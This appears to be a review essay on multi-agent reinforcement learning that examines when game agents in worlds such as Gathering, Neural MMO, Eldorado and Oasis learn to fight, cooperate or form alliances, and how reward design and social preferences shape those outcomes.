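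In another of their games, agents observe only whether the environment is productive or degraded. It degrades if any agent defects and recovers when all of them cooperate. Patient learners can then cooperate without knowing anything about their partners, because each protects its own future rewards by cooperating.

In Gathering, a player's network receives only its current view, so it cannot remember who shot it earlier. Apples take the same time to return however the players behave. A successful attack's main delayed effect is therefore to benefit the attacker, so more patient agents have more reason to attack.

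This makes attack rates from different experiments hard to compare. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 in a game where the threshold is 0.5. The difference comes from the researcher's choice of γ, so it isn't evidence about the learning algorithm.

Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering players were less aggressive when each network trained on a store of the most recent 1 million steps rather than 100,000. They suggest that extra experience with a rival helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps the player aim it.

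Agents with larger networks shot more, and according to DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, they did so at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because aiming takes more network capacity than walking to apples.

In Wolfpack, larger networks had the opposite effect, and the wolves learned to cooperate more. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward. The reward per wolf is higher if both are close, on the idea that two wolves can better guard the carcass from scavengers. Wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Both ways of cooperating require a wolf to keep track of its partner, which a lone hunter can ignore.

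Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted this difference. A larger network seems to favour whichever behaviour is harder to learn. But Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, and the effect may disappear once agents with the smaller network can also aim well.

More capable agents can also make a shortage worse when they cannot attack one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), AI agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When capacity was scarce, reinforcement learning and mixing different language models both made overload more likely. Whether sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

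### Gathering with programs written by language models

Two recent projects used Gathering again with a different kind of player. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked language models to write a program that controls the players, tested the program in the game, and let the models revise it three times. Ten players shared a larger map, and both apples and removed players returned after 25 steps. Gallego told the models to maximize reward per player and neither encouraged nor discouraged fighting.

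Some models received only the average reward between revisions of their programs, while others also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Among the programs Gallego inspected, those written with reward alone contained elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The programs written by models that also received the social measures divided the map so that each player collected the apples nearest to it, and they never attacked.

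The difference in apples collected was small. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten players collected a total of 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the social measures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.47 and 3.53, though separate results with the social measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58. A hand-written program that never fired and always walked to the nearest apple collected only 1.29. Peace alone was therefore not enough for a good harvest, because the players also had to avoid chasing the same apples.

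These programs do not show that self-interested players would avoid fighting. All ten players run the same program, so no player can gain at the others' expense by switching to a more aggressive one. Gallego (2026) makes this point in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* about a follow-up with four players, in which another AI agent redesigned the prompts, feedback and tools used to write the programs. Sharing one program turns the dilemma into a problem of joint planning, in which combat usually wastes time. All four runs of the follow-up reached between 2.47 and 2.52 apples per step, from starting points as low as 0.03. A test of individual incentives would let one player use a different program from the rest. It would also need to vary the apple supply to show whether scarcity still leads to conflict.

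### Survivor: hungry agents or paid attackers?

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, placed hundreds of agents in a world with 160 items of food at its centre. An agent could move, turn, or attack something in one of the eight neighbouring cells. All agents used copies of a single policy, and each game lasted 200 steps. Khan and colleagues ran 100 games after training with each population size:

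| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 230 | 630 |
| Food items per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Deaths | 3 (1%) | 140 (22%) |
| Food left | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller population studied by Khan and colleagues, the agents gathered food and left one another alone. In the larger one, agents near the food rushed to eat it, while those near the walls formed groups and attacked others. The study gives the size of the smaller population as 225 in some places and 230 in others.

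The reward for group attacks may explain this violence more simply than hunger does. An agent received 5 for eating, lost 1 for dying, and lost 0.01 at every step. It lost 0.1 for attacking alone but gained 1 for attacking as part of a group. An agent beside the food could earn more by eating, but one near the walls could earn most by joining a group attack, even if it didn't need food.

The results also suggest that agents did not need food to survive. If each item fed one agent, at least 67 of the 227 survivors in the smaller population ate nothing. Starvation therefore cannot explain the 140 deaths in the larger population, and the attackers were not fighting to avoid starving.

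Khan and colleagues trained the shared policy to maximise the total reward of all agents, so the agents were not self-interested learners. If three attackers each received the bonus for killing one victim, the attack itself would add 3 − 1 = 2 to that total. The policy could still favour killing, because the designers had made group attacks valuable.

The reported rewards are hard to reconcile with these rules. If agents could eat each item only once, the food was worth at most 160 × 5 = 800 to the entire population, yet the average reward in the smaller population was 946. Either group attacks provided some of that reward or the game had a rule missing from the description. A run with 630 agents and no bonus for group attacks would have shown how much of the violence came from crowding.

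### Neural MMO: spreading out and learning to kill

Agents in Neural MMO start with 32 units each of food and water, use 1 of each per step, and begin losing health when either runs out. An agent that finds no food or water dies after about 37 steps.

Suarez and colleagues trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put agents from different populations into the same world. Agents trained in larger populations consistently lived longer. Larger populations also explored more of the land on a fixed map, though this effect was less clear when the map changed from game to game. When Suarez and colleagues divided the agents into as many as eight "species", each with its own network, the species tended to settle in different regions.

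Suarez and colleagues measured exploration under conditions where meeting other agents was unfavourable, so their result does not show that agents prefer fleeing to fighting. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in a later version with combat switched off. Populations of up to 4 agents stayed near their starting points, while populations of up to 256 learned to search the whole map. Competition for food can therefore make agents spread out when they cannot fight over it.

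Agents in the 2021 version got −1 for dying and no other reward. With combat switched on, they learned to forage first and fight later. They also learned to target computer-controlled characters that did not fight back, gaining combat experience and better equipment. The table compares the average lifetimes, in time steps, of populations with and without combat.

| Agents and map | Lifetime without combat | Lifetime with combat | Kills per agent with combat |
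|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, small maps | 132 | 52 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written programs, small maps | 252 | 77 | 0.69 |
| Trained networks, large maps | 356 | 57 | 0.96 |
| Hand-written programs, large maps | 3,224 | 426 | 0.71 |

On small maps, trained agents that could fight lived only about 40 percent as long as those that couldn't. They averaged one kill per lifetime, so other agents must have caused nearly every death. The cause of the shorter lives is clearer in the hand-written programs. Both versions looked for food in the same way, but the combat version also attacked agents it judged weaker and fled from stronger ones. These abilities shortened the average life because every other agent had them too.

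Individual agents still had reason to learn to fight. In the 2019 experiments, populations trained with combat easily outperformed populations trained only to forage when the two met in a world that allowed combat. Yet all agents lived longer in a world without fighting. This pattern resembles the fear motive in a social dilemma, although Suarez and colleagues did not compute a payoff matrix.

In the Neural MMO experiments, agents learned to kill when survival was their only goal. Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents and whether they could fight, but not the food supply, so the experiments do not show that scarcer food makes agents kill more. Later versions are even less suited to answering this question. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a competition that gave each of 128 agents a task, such as reaching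 a place or acquiring an item. Some tasks were to defeat other agents, so agents may have fought because of their task.

### When agents flee and when they fight

Neural MMO also offers some evidence on how agents respond to a neighbour. Each network estimates how long its agent will live, with later steps discounted. Suarez and colleagues recorded how this estimate changed as they placed an imaginary second agent at each position around the first. After a few minutes of training, the maps showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance. In preliminary runs where agents learned to choose their own targets, the maps also showed small squares within attack range where the estimate was high, apparently because agents had come to treat neighbours as targets as well as threats. In the main runs, the game always aimed attacks at the agent with the lowest health, so the networks learned how to attack but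 did not learn to choose a target.

A simple calculation shows how hunger could affect this choice. Suppose an agent expects to live L more steps if it avoids a fight, and that killing a neighbour gives it enough food and water for another G steps. If the agent dies in the fight with probability r, it can expect to live (1 − r)(L + G) steps by fighting. This is more than L if

r < G/(L + G).

A fatal melee blow in Neural MMO brings 10 units each of food and water, so G is about 10. An agent that expects to live 100 more steps should fight only if its risk of dying is below 9 percent. One that expects to live 5 more steps should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, because it loses less by dying. Scarcity can therefore encourage fighting by shortening the life an agent expects, even if the loot stays the same.

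The expected lifetime L also depends on whether the agent can reach uneaten food elsewhere. If it can, leaving is better than a dangerous fight. Neural MMO's large maps often make this possible. In Gathering, both players depend on the same apples, so a player that flees gives them up. In Survivor, agents near the walls were already far from the food, and the reward for group attacks gave them something to gain besides food.

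*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) supports the idea that scarcity can favour avoidance. Its agents inherit weights that determine how rewarding they find being near other agents. As food became scarcer, more of the prey evolved to find other prey unpleasant. Foraging alone was apparently more useful to them than grouping together for protection. The comparison uses five runs each for the scarcest and richest settings, after many other runs in the rich setting ended in extinction.

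The amount of fighting also depends on how much damage an attack does. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of up to 60,000 agents whose small neural networks changed only by mutation and selection. The agents had to collect water, energy and a material needed for reproduction, and could take what a dead agent left behind. At full strength, an attack killed every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker. At half strength, a single attack no longer killed a healthy agent, and both the number of attacks and the share that killed fell considerably. The population grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had little further effect.

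Better eyesight had a more mixed effect. It helped agents find both food and victims, which made attacks rarer but more deadly. In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, agents without sight attacked in about 3.2 percent of steps, and agents that could see a nine-by-nine area attacked in 1.5 percent. The sighted agents killed about 0.73 others per attack, while the blind ones killed 0.31. Bejjani and colleagues ran each setting four times and did not test how the food supply affected violence.

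Taking food without causing injury may even help a group. In boxingbytes' *Building a minimal multi agent society*, a blog post about a small survival game, four learning agents can steal all the food another agent carries but cannot hurt one another. The only reward is −1 for dying. Agents survived longer on average in periods with more stealing. boxingbytes suggests that theft can feed a starving agent, which is plausible if the victim has more than it needs. But agents that live longer may also meet more often and so have more chances to steal. The runs were unstable even with identical settings, and in this version food regrew no matter how much the agents took.

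## Can agents learn peace if they care about one another's survival?

Agents in Neural MMO lived longer in worlds without combat, but each still had reason to learn to fight. Training might remove that reason if each agent's objective also included the others' welfare. Ivanov and colleagues tried this in Eldorado, their two-agent game in which each blow steals food and water.

Food in Eldorado is limited, but water never runs out. An agent recovers health only while it has more than 16 units of both. It can attack and move in the same turn, so attacking doesn't slow it down. An agent that survives 1,000 steps gets a reward of 1, and one that dies earlier gets −1. The learners discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so at the start, a death 100 steps away counts as −0.37 and surviving all 1,000 steps counts as only 0.00004. The agents therefore learn mainly from the penalty for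 dying, which counts for less the later they die.

Self-interested learners coordinated their movements but kept attacking each other, with a reported lifetime of about 800 steps. Ivanov and colleagues call this figure the average lifetime in their text, but in their graph captions they describe it as the sum of both agents' lifetimes, which would mean about 400 steps each. Either way, the agents fell well short of the 1,000 steps that peaceful agents could reach in the same world.

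### A weight on the group's welfare

To make agents care about each other, Ivanov and colleagues gave each one a mixed objective:

(1 − λ) × own reward + λ × group welfare

The prosociality weight λ runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for a wholly social one. Every agent has the same fixed weight, unlike in Baker's experiments with randomised preferences. If group welfare is the sum of the two agents' rewards, an agent's own reward always has weight (1 − λ) + λ = 1, and the other's has weight λ. An agent with λ = 0.5 will give up one unit of reward to bring the other more than two.

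In the earlier food patch example, two peaceful agents get 6 units each, a lone attacker gets 10 and its victim 1, and two attackers get 3 each. Leaving a peaceful neighbour alone is worth 6 + 6λ and attacking it is worth 10 + λ, so peace is better if λ is above 4/5. Giving way to an attacker is worth 1 + 10λ and fighting back is worth 3 + 3λ, so giving way is better if λ is above 2/7. In the notation of the payoff conditions, greed disappears above (T − R)/(R − S) and fear above (P − S)/(T − P). Between the two thresholds, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken, in which an agent attacks a peaceful neighbour but gives way to an aggressive one.

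Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the danger of too much concern for others with a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one agent can also sacrifice itself. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff:

| | Column defects | Column cooperates | Column sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row defects | 5, 5 | 15, 0 | 21, 0 |
| Row cooperates | 0, 15 | 10, 10 | 21, 0 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 10 + 10λ and defecting is worth 15, so cooperating is better above λ = 0.5. The threshold is the same against a defector, where cooperating is worth 15λ and defecting is worth 5 + 5λ. If the row agent cooperates, the column agent can also sacrifice, which is worth 21λ to it. Sacrificing is better than cooperating above λ = 10/11 (about 0.91), where the column agent gives up all 10 of its units to raise the total from 20 to 21.

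The agents that Ivanov and colleagues trained switched at lower values of λ than this. They learned over 100,000 rounds, with λ set at intervals of 0.1. Both agents defected up to λ = 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8, and from 0.9 the column agent sacrificed itself. The payoffs at λ = 0.9 are nearly tied, with sacrifice worth 18.9 and cooperation 19. The switch at λ = 0.4 is harder to explain, since an agent still gets 15 by defecting against a cooperator and only 14 by cooperating. One possible reason is that mutual defection is no longer stable at that value. Against a defector, the column agent does better to sacrifice than to defect when 21λ is more than 5 + 5λ, or above λ = 5/16 (about 0.31). This could explain why the agents abandoned mutual defection, but not why they settled on mutual cooperation.

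### Training the selfish and social parts separately

The simplest way to use the mixed objective is to give each agent the mixed reward at every step. But an agent's reward then depends partly on what the other agent did, so its network has to learn which part its own action caused, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Existing algorithms addressed this problem for fully cooperative teams but did not account for the agents' separate interests.

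BAROCCO, a method by Ivanov and colleagues, gives each agent a selfish part and a social part. The selfish part predicts the agent's own future rewards, and the social part predicts how the agent's action will affect the group's welfare. The method weights the selfish prediction by 1 − λ and the social prediction by λ, and uses the result to choose or learn actions. Suppose attacking scores 0.2 higher than walking away on the selfish part and 0.4 lower on the social part. The agent walks away if 0.4λ is more than 0.2(1 − λ), which means λ is above one third.

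There are two versions of BAROCCO, which differ in how they learn:

- The Q-learning version chooses actions by their estimated value, as the players in Gathering did. Its social part uses QMIX, an algorithm that learns one estimate for the group and splits it into each agent's contribution.
- The actor-critic version trains one network to choose actions and others, the critics, to judge them. Its social part uses COMA, which compares the expected group welfare after an action with the average over all the actions the agent might have chosen, while holding the other agent's action fixed.

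Ivanov and colleagues also tested the simple mixed reward, as well as QMIX and COMA on their own, with fully social agents. They ran each experiment three times. The social methods in the table use λ = 1 unless it gives another value.

| Objective | Actor-critic agents | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | About 800 steps, with fighting | About 800 steps, with fighting |
| BAROCCO, sum of both agents' welfare | Longer total life, but mostly for one agent | Both survive |
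| BAROCCO, welfare of the worse-off agent | Both survive | Both survive |
| BAROCCO, sum, with lower λ | Both survive; best at λ = 0.5 | Slightly worse at first; fighting returns at λ = 0.3 or below |
| Simple mixed reward | Very short lives | Shorter lives than selfish agents |
| COMA or QMIX alone | COMA: very short lives | QMIX: longer lives than selfish agents, slightly shorter than with BAROCCO |

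Concern for the other agent can stop the fighting in Eldorado, but how much is needed depends on the learning method. The Q-learning agents stayed peaceful at λ = 0.4 and did best when fully social. When the actor-critic agents were fully social, one agent took all the supplies, and a more selfish objective corrected this.

In larger games, researchers have looked for a similar threshold by making agents share their rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep if the dilemma is to disappear. In the food patch example, this level is 5/9. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for gridworlds by training selfish agents, then raising the share of reward they give away. In one of these games, Commons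 Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never regrow once stripped bare.

When agents kept 33 percent of their own reward and split the rest, the group earned an average of 295 over five runs, compared with 540 when they kept 29 percent. This change raised the value of another agent's apple from one third to two fifths of the value of the agent's own. The threshold is close to the one for Q-learning agents in Eldorado, but this may be a coincidence, since the dilemma in Commons Harvest is about overharvesting rather than robbery.

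### The sum or the minimum

Eldorado has enough food for both agents to live long, and their combined lifespan would be greater than if one died early. Maximising the sum therefore did not require either agent to suffer. Ivanov and colleagues describe the one-sided result as a local optimum, meaning an arrangement that small changes in behaviour do not improve. With λ = 0.5, an agent's own death counts twice as much as the other's, which gives the exploited agent more reason to resist. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the total is highest when one agent gets nothing.

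Other measures of group welfare give more weight to the agent that is worse off. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace the sum with proportional fairness, which adds the logarithms of the agents' payoffs. This ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the payoffs. Suppose that two agents' lifetimes could turn out in three ways:

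| Lifetimes in steps | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 and 400 | 1,400 | 400,000 | 400 |
| 500 and 500 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 |

The equal outcome ranks last by sum and first by minimum. By product, it ranks below the unequal outcome in the second row but above the more unequal one in the first.

Xu and colleagues show that an agent with the logarithmic objective leaves a peaceful partner alone if its weight on the other is at least log(T/R)/log(R/S). For the food patch this is log(10/6)/log(6), or about 0.29, compared with 0.8 when agents add up units of food. The threshold is lower because the logarithm depends on proportional changes, and an attack raises the attacker's food by two thirds but cuts the victim's by five sixths. If an attack leaves the victim with almost nothing, even a very small weight prevents it.

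Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a formula that includes all these measures as special cases:

u = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, the objective is the ordinary average when ρ = 1. It approaches the square root of the product as ρ approaches 0, and the minimum as ρ approaches minus infinity. Wei and colleagues trained agents with this objective in two apple-gathering games where players could punish one another with a beam. These agents earned more in total than the comparison agents, and their earnings were spread more equally.

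The minimum works less well when only one of two agents can survive. If welfare is one for an agent that lives and zero for one that dies, the minimum is zero whether one agent dies or both do. An agent trained only on the minimum would then have no reason to prefer one survivor to none, while training on the sum would give it a reason to save one.

A method can also adjust the balance during training instead of using a fixed λ. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, train separate predictions of an agent's own return and the group's average return, as BAROCCO does. When a change to the network would raise one return and lower the other, their method favours the lower return and removes the part of the change that would reduce the higher one. An agent therefore learns more selfishly when it is doing worse than average and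 more socially when it is doing better. They prove that the two returns converge if such conflicts keep recurring and other conditions hold.

### The race to die

The simple mixed reward gave agents in Eldorado a reason to die quickly. Each agent received the sum of both agents' rewards only while it was alive, and that sum included a penalty of −1 when either agent died. An agent that died first therefore escaped the penalty for the other's death.

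Suppose one agent dies at step 100 and the other at step 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties are worth the following at the start:

| How the penalty counts | Agent that dies at step 100 | Agent that dies at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Own death only | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Both deaths, until the agent itself dies | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Both deaths, in full | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The second row is for the simple mixed reward. Under this rule, an agent whose rival will die at step 200 gets −0.135 if it dies at step 199 and −0.183 if it lives until step 300. It gets a higher reward by dying just before its rival, which then has the same reason to die a little earlier. An agent that could outlive the other by about 460 steps would do better to stay alive, but untrained agents are unlikely to live that long. Dead agents in Eldorado also reappear at once, so a survivor might receive penalties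 for several more deaths.

BAROCCO uses the rule in the third row, which adds up the predicted future rewards of both agents. Each agent's objective therefore includes the other's death, even if the other dies later, so postponing either death improves both agents' scores.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Ivanov and colleagues also tested the methods in Harvest, a game like Commons Harvest in which five agents pick apples for exactly 1,000 steps, so no agent can leave early to avoid a penalty. The simple mixed reward, which did so badly in Eldorado, collected the most apples of any method. But the explanation may be incomplete, because QMIX also trained on the shared penalty in Eldorado and its agents outlived selfish ones. Whether the race begins seems to depend on both the reward and how the algorithm treats the death of one agent.

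In Harvest, agents trained on the minimum reward at every step did no better than selfish ones. Agents seldom pick apples at the same moment, so the smallest reward in a step is almost always zero, however fairly they share over time. BAROCCO instead takes the minimum of the agents' predicted total rewards. Its agents collected slightly fewer apples than when they maximised the sum, but shared them much more evenly.

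### When a rival's death ends the game

Self-interested agents can also learn peace if they lose something when a rival dies. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, placed two agents in a walled room with simulated physics instead of a grid. They could strike each other with a short weapon and pick up items that restored health. A circular safe zone gradually shrank to nothing, and agents outside it took damage, so nobody could survive forever. Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps in each of four variants:

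| Variant | Reward per step | Reward for killing or dying | Game ends when | Kills after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 alive, 0 dead | None | Both are dead | Fewer than one per game, but the most of the four |
| 2 | +1 alive, −1 dead | None | One is left | Almost none |
| 3, with movable boxes | +1 alive, −1 dead | None | One is left | Almost none |
| 4, with movable boxes | +1 alive, −1 dead | +100 for a kill, −100 for dying | One is left | Close to none, rising slowly |

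Agents in the first variant almost always attacked when the other agent came within range, though they did not hunt each other. In the second, agents often swung their weapons when nobody was near but almost stopped when the other agent came within range. In the third, they attacked the boxes rather than each other.

The reason is probably the rule for ending the game rather than the penalty for being dead. In the second and third variants, the game ended as soon as one agent died, so the two agents' total rewards differed by only 1. But the survivor also stopped earning 1 per step. If an agent killed its rival when it could have lived another 200 steps, it gave up future rewards worth about 87 after discounting. In the first variant, the killer kept earning rewards and no longer faced attacks or competition for healing items.

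This explanation is less convincing for the fourth variant. Fanti suggests that agents avoided early fights because surviving could bring much more reward than a kill. That is true of the undiscounted total, but with a discount factor of 0.99, even a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100, the same as one kill. The agents had little to gain by waiting and could lose 100 if the other struck first. They also followed the safe zone and collected healing items less reliably than agents in the other variants, so they may have learned the game less well.

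Peace also broke down when four agents played in two teams, even in variants where the game ended once only one team was left. Agents almost always attacked opponents within range. A team of two can lose one member without ending the game, so an agent could kill one opponent and still keep earning rewards. Agents spread out, sometimes into the dangerous area outside the safe zone, and Fanti suggests they had learned to fear being close to others.

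Agents whose survival is linked do not always help each other. In Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, one agent controlled all the food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner. The game ended if either went hungry for ten steps in a row. Agents that cared only about their own hunger seldom passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. Over 20 runs, agents learned to share only when their objective also included the partner's hunger, at half the weight of their own. Fanti's agents lost a steady stream of reward when the game ended. Yoshida and Man rewarded agents for reducing hunger rather than for each step alive, so their agents lost little reward if the game ended early.

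### When social preferences lead to attacks

Some forms of concern for others can increase fighting. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven agents in a version of Commons Harvest with a harmful beam. Firing it costs the shooter 1 apple's worth of reward and costs the target 50. The agents do not need apples to survive, so the results concern violence over income rather than over life itself. The table gives averages over eight runs for several objectives:

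| Objective | Total reward | Lowest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 211 | 27.9 |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' | 657 | 0.6 |
| The same, with the others' rewards estimated | 416 | 8.5 |
| Own reward minus a penalty for inequality | −1,935 | −771 |
| Own reward, rescaled | 302 | 31.2 |

Agents that valued the others' rewards tripled the total number of apples, mainly by leaving apples to regrow, but one agent took about 560 of the 657. Because the others valued its reward, they could benefit from its apples without eating any. In the third row, each agent judged how well the others were doing by applying a model of its own reward to what it saw happen to them. This produced fewer apples, but fewer of them went to a single agent.

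Agents with the inequality penalty lost reward for earning either more or less than the others. The penalty for earning more can encourage sharing, but the penalty for earning less gives an agent a reason to shoot whoever is ahead. If one of the other six leads by 60, a shot that takes 1 from the shooter's reward narrows the gap by 49. With a weight α on falling behind, this reduces the penalty by about 49α/6, or 8α, so the shot can be worthwhile even when α is fairly small. Apples always add to the total, so only the beam could have made it negative. The result varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent margin of 4,576 in either direction, so the average is a poor guide to how much these agents usually fight.

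In the last row, Mohamed and colleagues only multiplied each agent's own reward by a constant, without using any information about the others. The poorest agent did better than under any other objective in the table, and the total was higher than for ordinary selfish agents. Changing the scale of rewards can affect how agents learn, so a better outcome after adding a social preference does not necessarily come from concern for others.

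## When do agents form alliances against others?

When three agents share a food patch, any two can join forces against the third, so each must guess who will side with whom as well as whether the others will attack. The most detailed evidence on whether learning agents can form such alliances comes from Baker, whose survival game Oasis has three agents and enough food for two.

The rules of Oasis make an ally very valuable. An agent starts with the maximum of 20 units of health and loses 1 per step. On each step it can move and also either eat or attack. An attack takes 5 units from a chosen agent that is close by and in front of the attacker. A lone attacker therefore needs four steps to kill a rival that starts at full health and isn't eating, and a rival that strikes back each time will kill the attacker at the same moment. Two attackers need only two steps. If the victim aims both blows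 at one of them, that attacker ends with 8 units and the other with 18.

The healthier attacker can then keep its ally or kill it in two more steps. The dead agent will return at full health after 100 steps and might make a stronger partner. But two others may later join to attack an agent that betrays its allies. Baker treats this choice as a social dilemma, because betrayal can bring a quick gain but a lasting alliance is worth more.

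### Why self-interested learners fail to team up

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma between two players that arises from how the remaining players behave. The researchers studied games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, so two players can both gain only at the expense of a third.

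In the game Matching, three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, each gets a third of the prize. If one player differs, it gets nothing and the other two get half each. Suppose the third player never changes its action. The other two do best if both pick the opposite one, but a player that does so alone gets nothing, much like an agent that attacks a strong rival when its partner fails to join in. Learners did not find this alliance unless they started with it. Otherwise, they ended up matching the third player, for a third of the prize each.

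Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 three-player games and found an alliance dilemma in 54 percent of them. They also trained agents in Gifting, where each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn gives one away or discards it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players can beat the third by swapping chips, but self-interested learners soon discarded everything and tied. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another player's choices, the copied player learned to give the program chips. Two learners that could sign binding contracts also formed an alliance against a third that could not.

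Although Gifting has no food or fighting, its results suggest that self-interested learners can maintain an alliance with a partner that already reciprocates but struggle to start one with each other. Khan and colleagues directly rewarded the agents in Survivor for attacking in groups, so that game doesn't contradict this finding.

Two agents can also end up attacking the same opponent without any agreement. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses duels with three participants, in which each shoots at its most dangerous opponent. If a randomly chosen survivor shoots on each turn, and the three hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time, the two weaker players both shoot at the best shot, and nobody shoots at the worst until one of the others is dead. The worst shot wins 36 percent of the time, the middle one 35 percent and the best 29 percent. This advantage depends on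 who the players target. In the main Neural MMO runs, the game aimed every attack at the agent with the lowest health, so being weak did not protect an agent in this way.

### Training with uncertain friends

Baker's method is called randomized uncertain social preferences, or RUSP. Instead of giving all agents the same fixed concern for the group, as BAROCCO does, it changes how much they care about one another in every episode of training:

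1. Divide the agents into groups at random. Three agents may form one group, a pair and a loner, or three loners, each with equal probability.
2. Draw random weights within each group. An agent's training reward is the weighted average of its own reward and those of the others in its group, and it may value another agent more than itself.
3. Give each agent a noisy reading of every weight, together with the noise level. The noise levels are drawn separately for each agent and each weight, so one agent may know that two others are friends while another can only guess.
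4. Let the agents play, and train them on the weighted rewards.

Suppose agent A puts a weight of 0.6 on its own reward and 0.4 on B's. If A takes food that raises its own reward by 5 and lowers B's by 10, its training reward changes by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. In an episode where A is a loner, taking the same food raises its training reward by 5. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, where each agent receives only its own reward and knows that the others do too.

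The noise makes an agent pay attention to what others do. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be a friend or a stranger, and that friends help 90 percent of the time and strangers 20 percent. If B helps, the chance that B is a friend rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. If B does not help, the chance falls to 11 percent. So A benefits from helping agents that have helped and avoiding or punishing the rest. This gives B a reason to help even if it is a stranger, because A will then treat it as a friend.

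Baker first tested randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP) in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that averaged ten rounds in training. Self-interested learners always defected. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. These results are averages over ten runs.

Further tests suggest that agents need different information to develop reciprocity. When both agents received the same noisy readings, they learned only to defect. When they received different readings with the same noise level, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. Reciprocity also never developed when teammates shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew who was on which team, so agents had nothing to learn from one another's behavior.

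Agents can also learn from games they only watch. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In a test, one agent sat out until the last round and then played against a program for the first time. It usually treated the program the way the program had treated others. Agents trained selfishly or without noise never learned to do this. Remembering an ally was harder. After cooperating with one partner for a few rounds, agents favoured it over a defector, but far from perfectly, and only if they had often trained against older versions of themselves.

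In Prisoner's Buddy, a game about choosing partners, two agents that choose each other gain 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. If A leaves its partner B for C, and C chooses A while B still does too, A gains 3 points that round and B loses 2. With five players, self-interested learners stopped choosing anyone and earned nothing, while agents trained with RUSP formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole game. The agents had four unscored steps before each scoring round to settle who would pair with whom, which is more time than agents in a fight usually get.

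### Two against one in Oasis

In Oasis, agents receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and −100 for dying. Agents trained with RUSP died less and earned more on average than self-interested learners. Among the self-interested learners, each agent suffered about a third of the deaths. With enough noise in RUSP training, up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Baker measured deaths rather than attacks, so the results do not show whether RUSP made agents attack less often.

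Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and keeping the third away from the food. The deaths may also be uneven because a dead agent returns at the edge of the play area, perhaps far from the food, so one early defeat could lead to more. But this rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it also applied to self-interested learners, whose deaths stayed even. The coalitions were imperfect. When Baker fixed the teams at two against one in training, the pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than agents trained with RUSP. Learning was also slow, with 1,000 rounds of training using about 3.8 million episodes.

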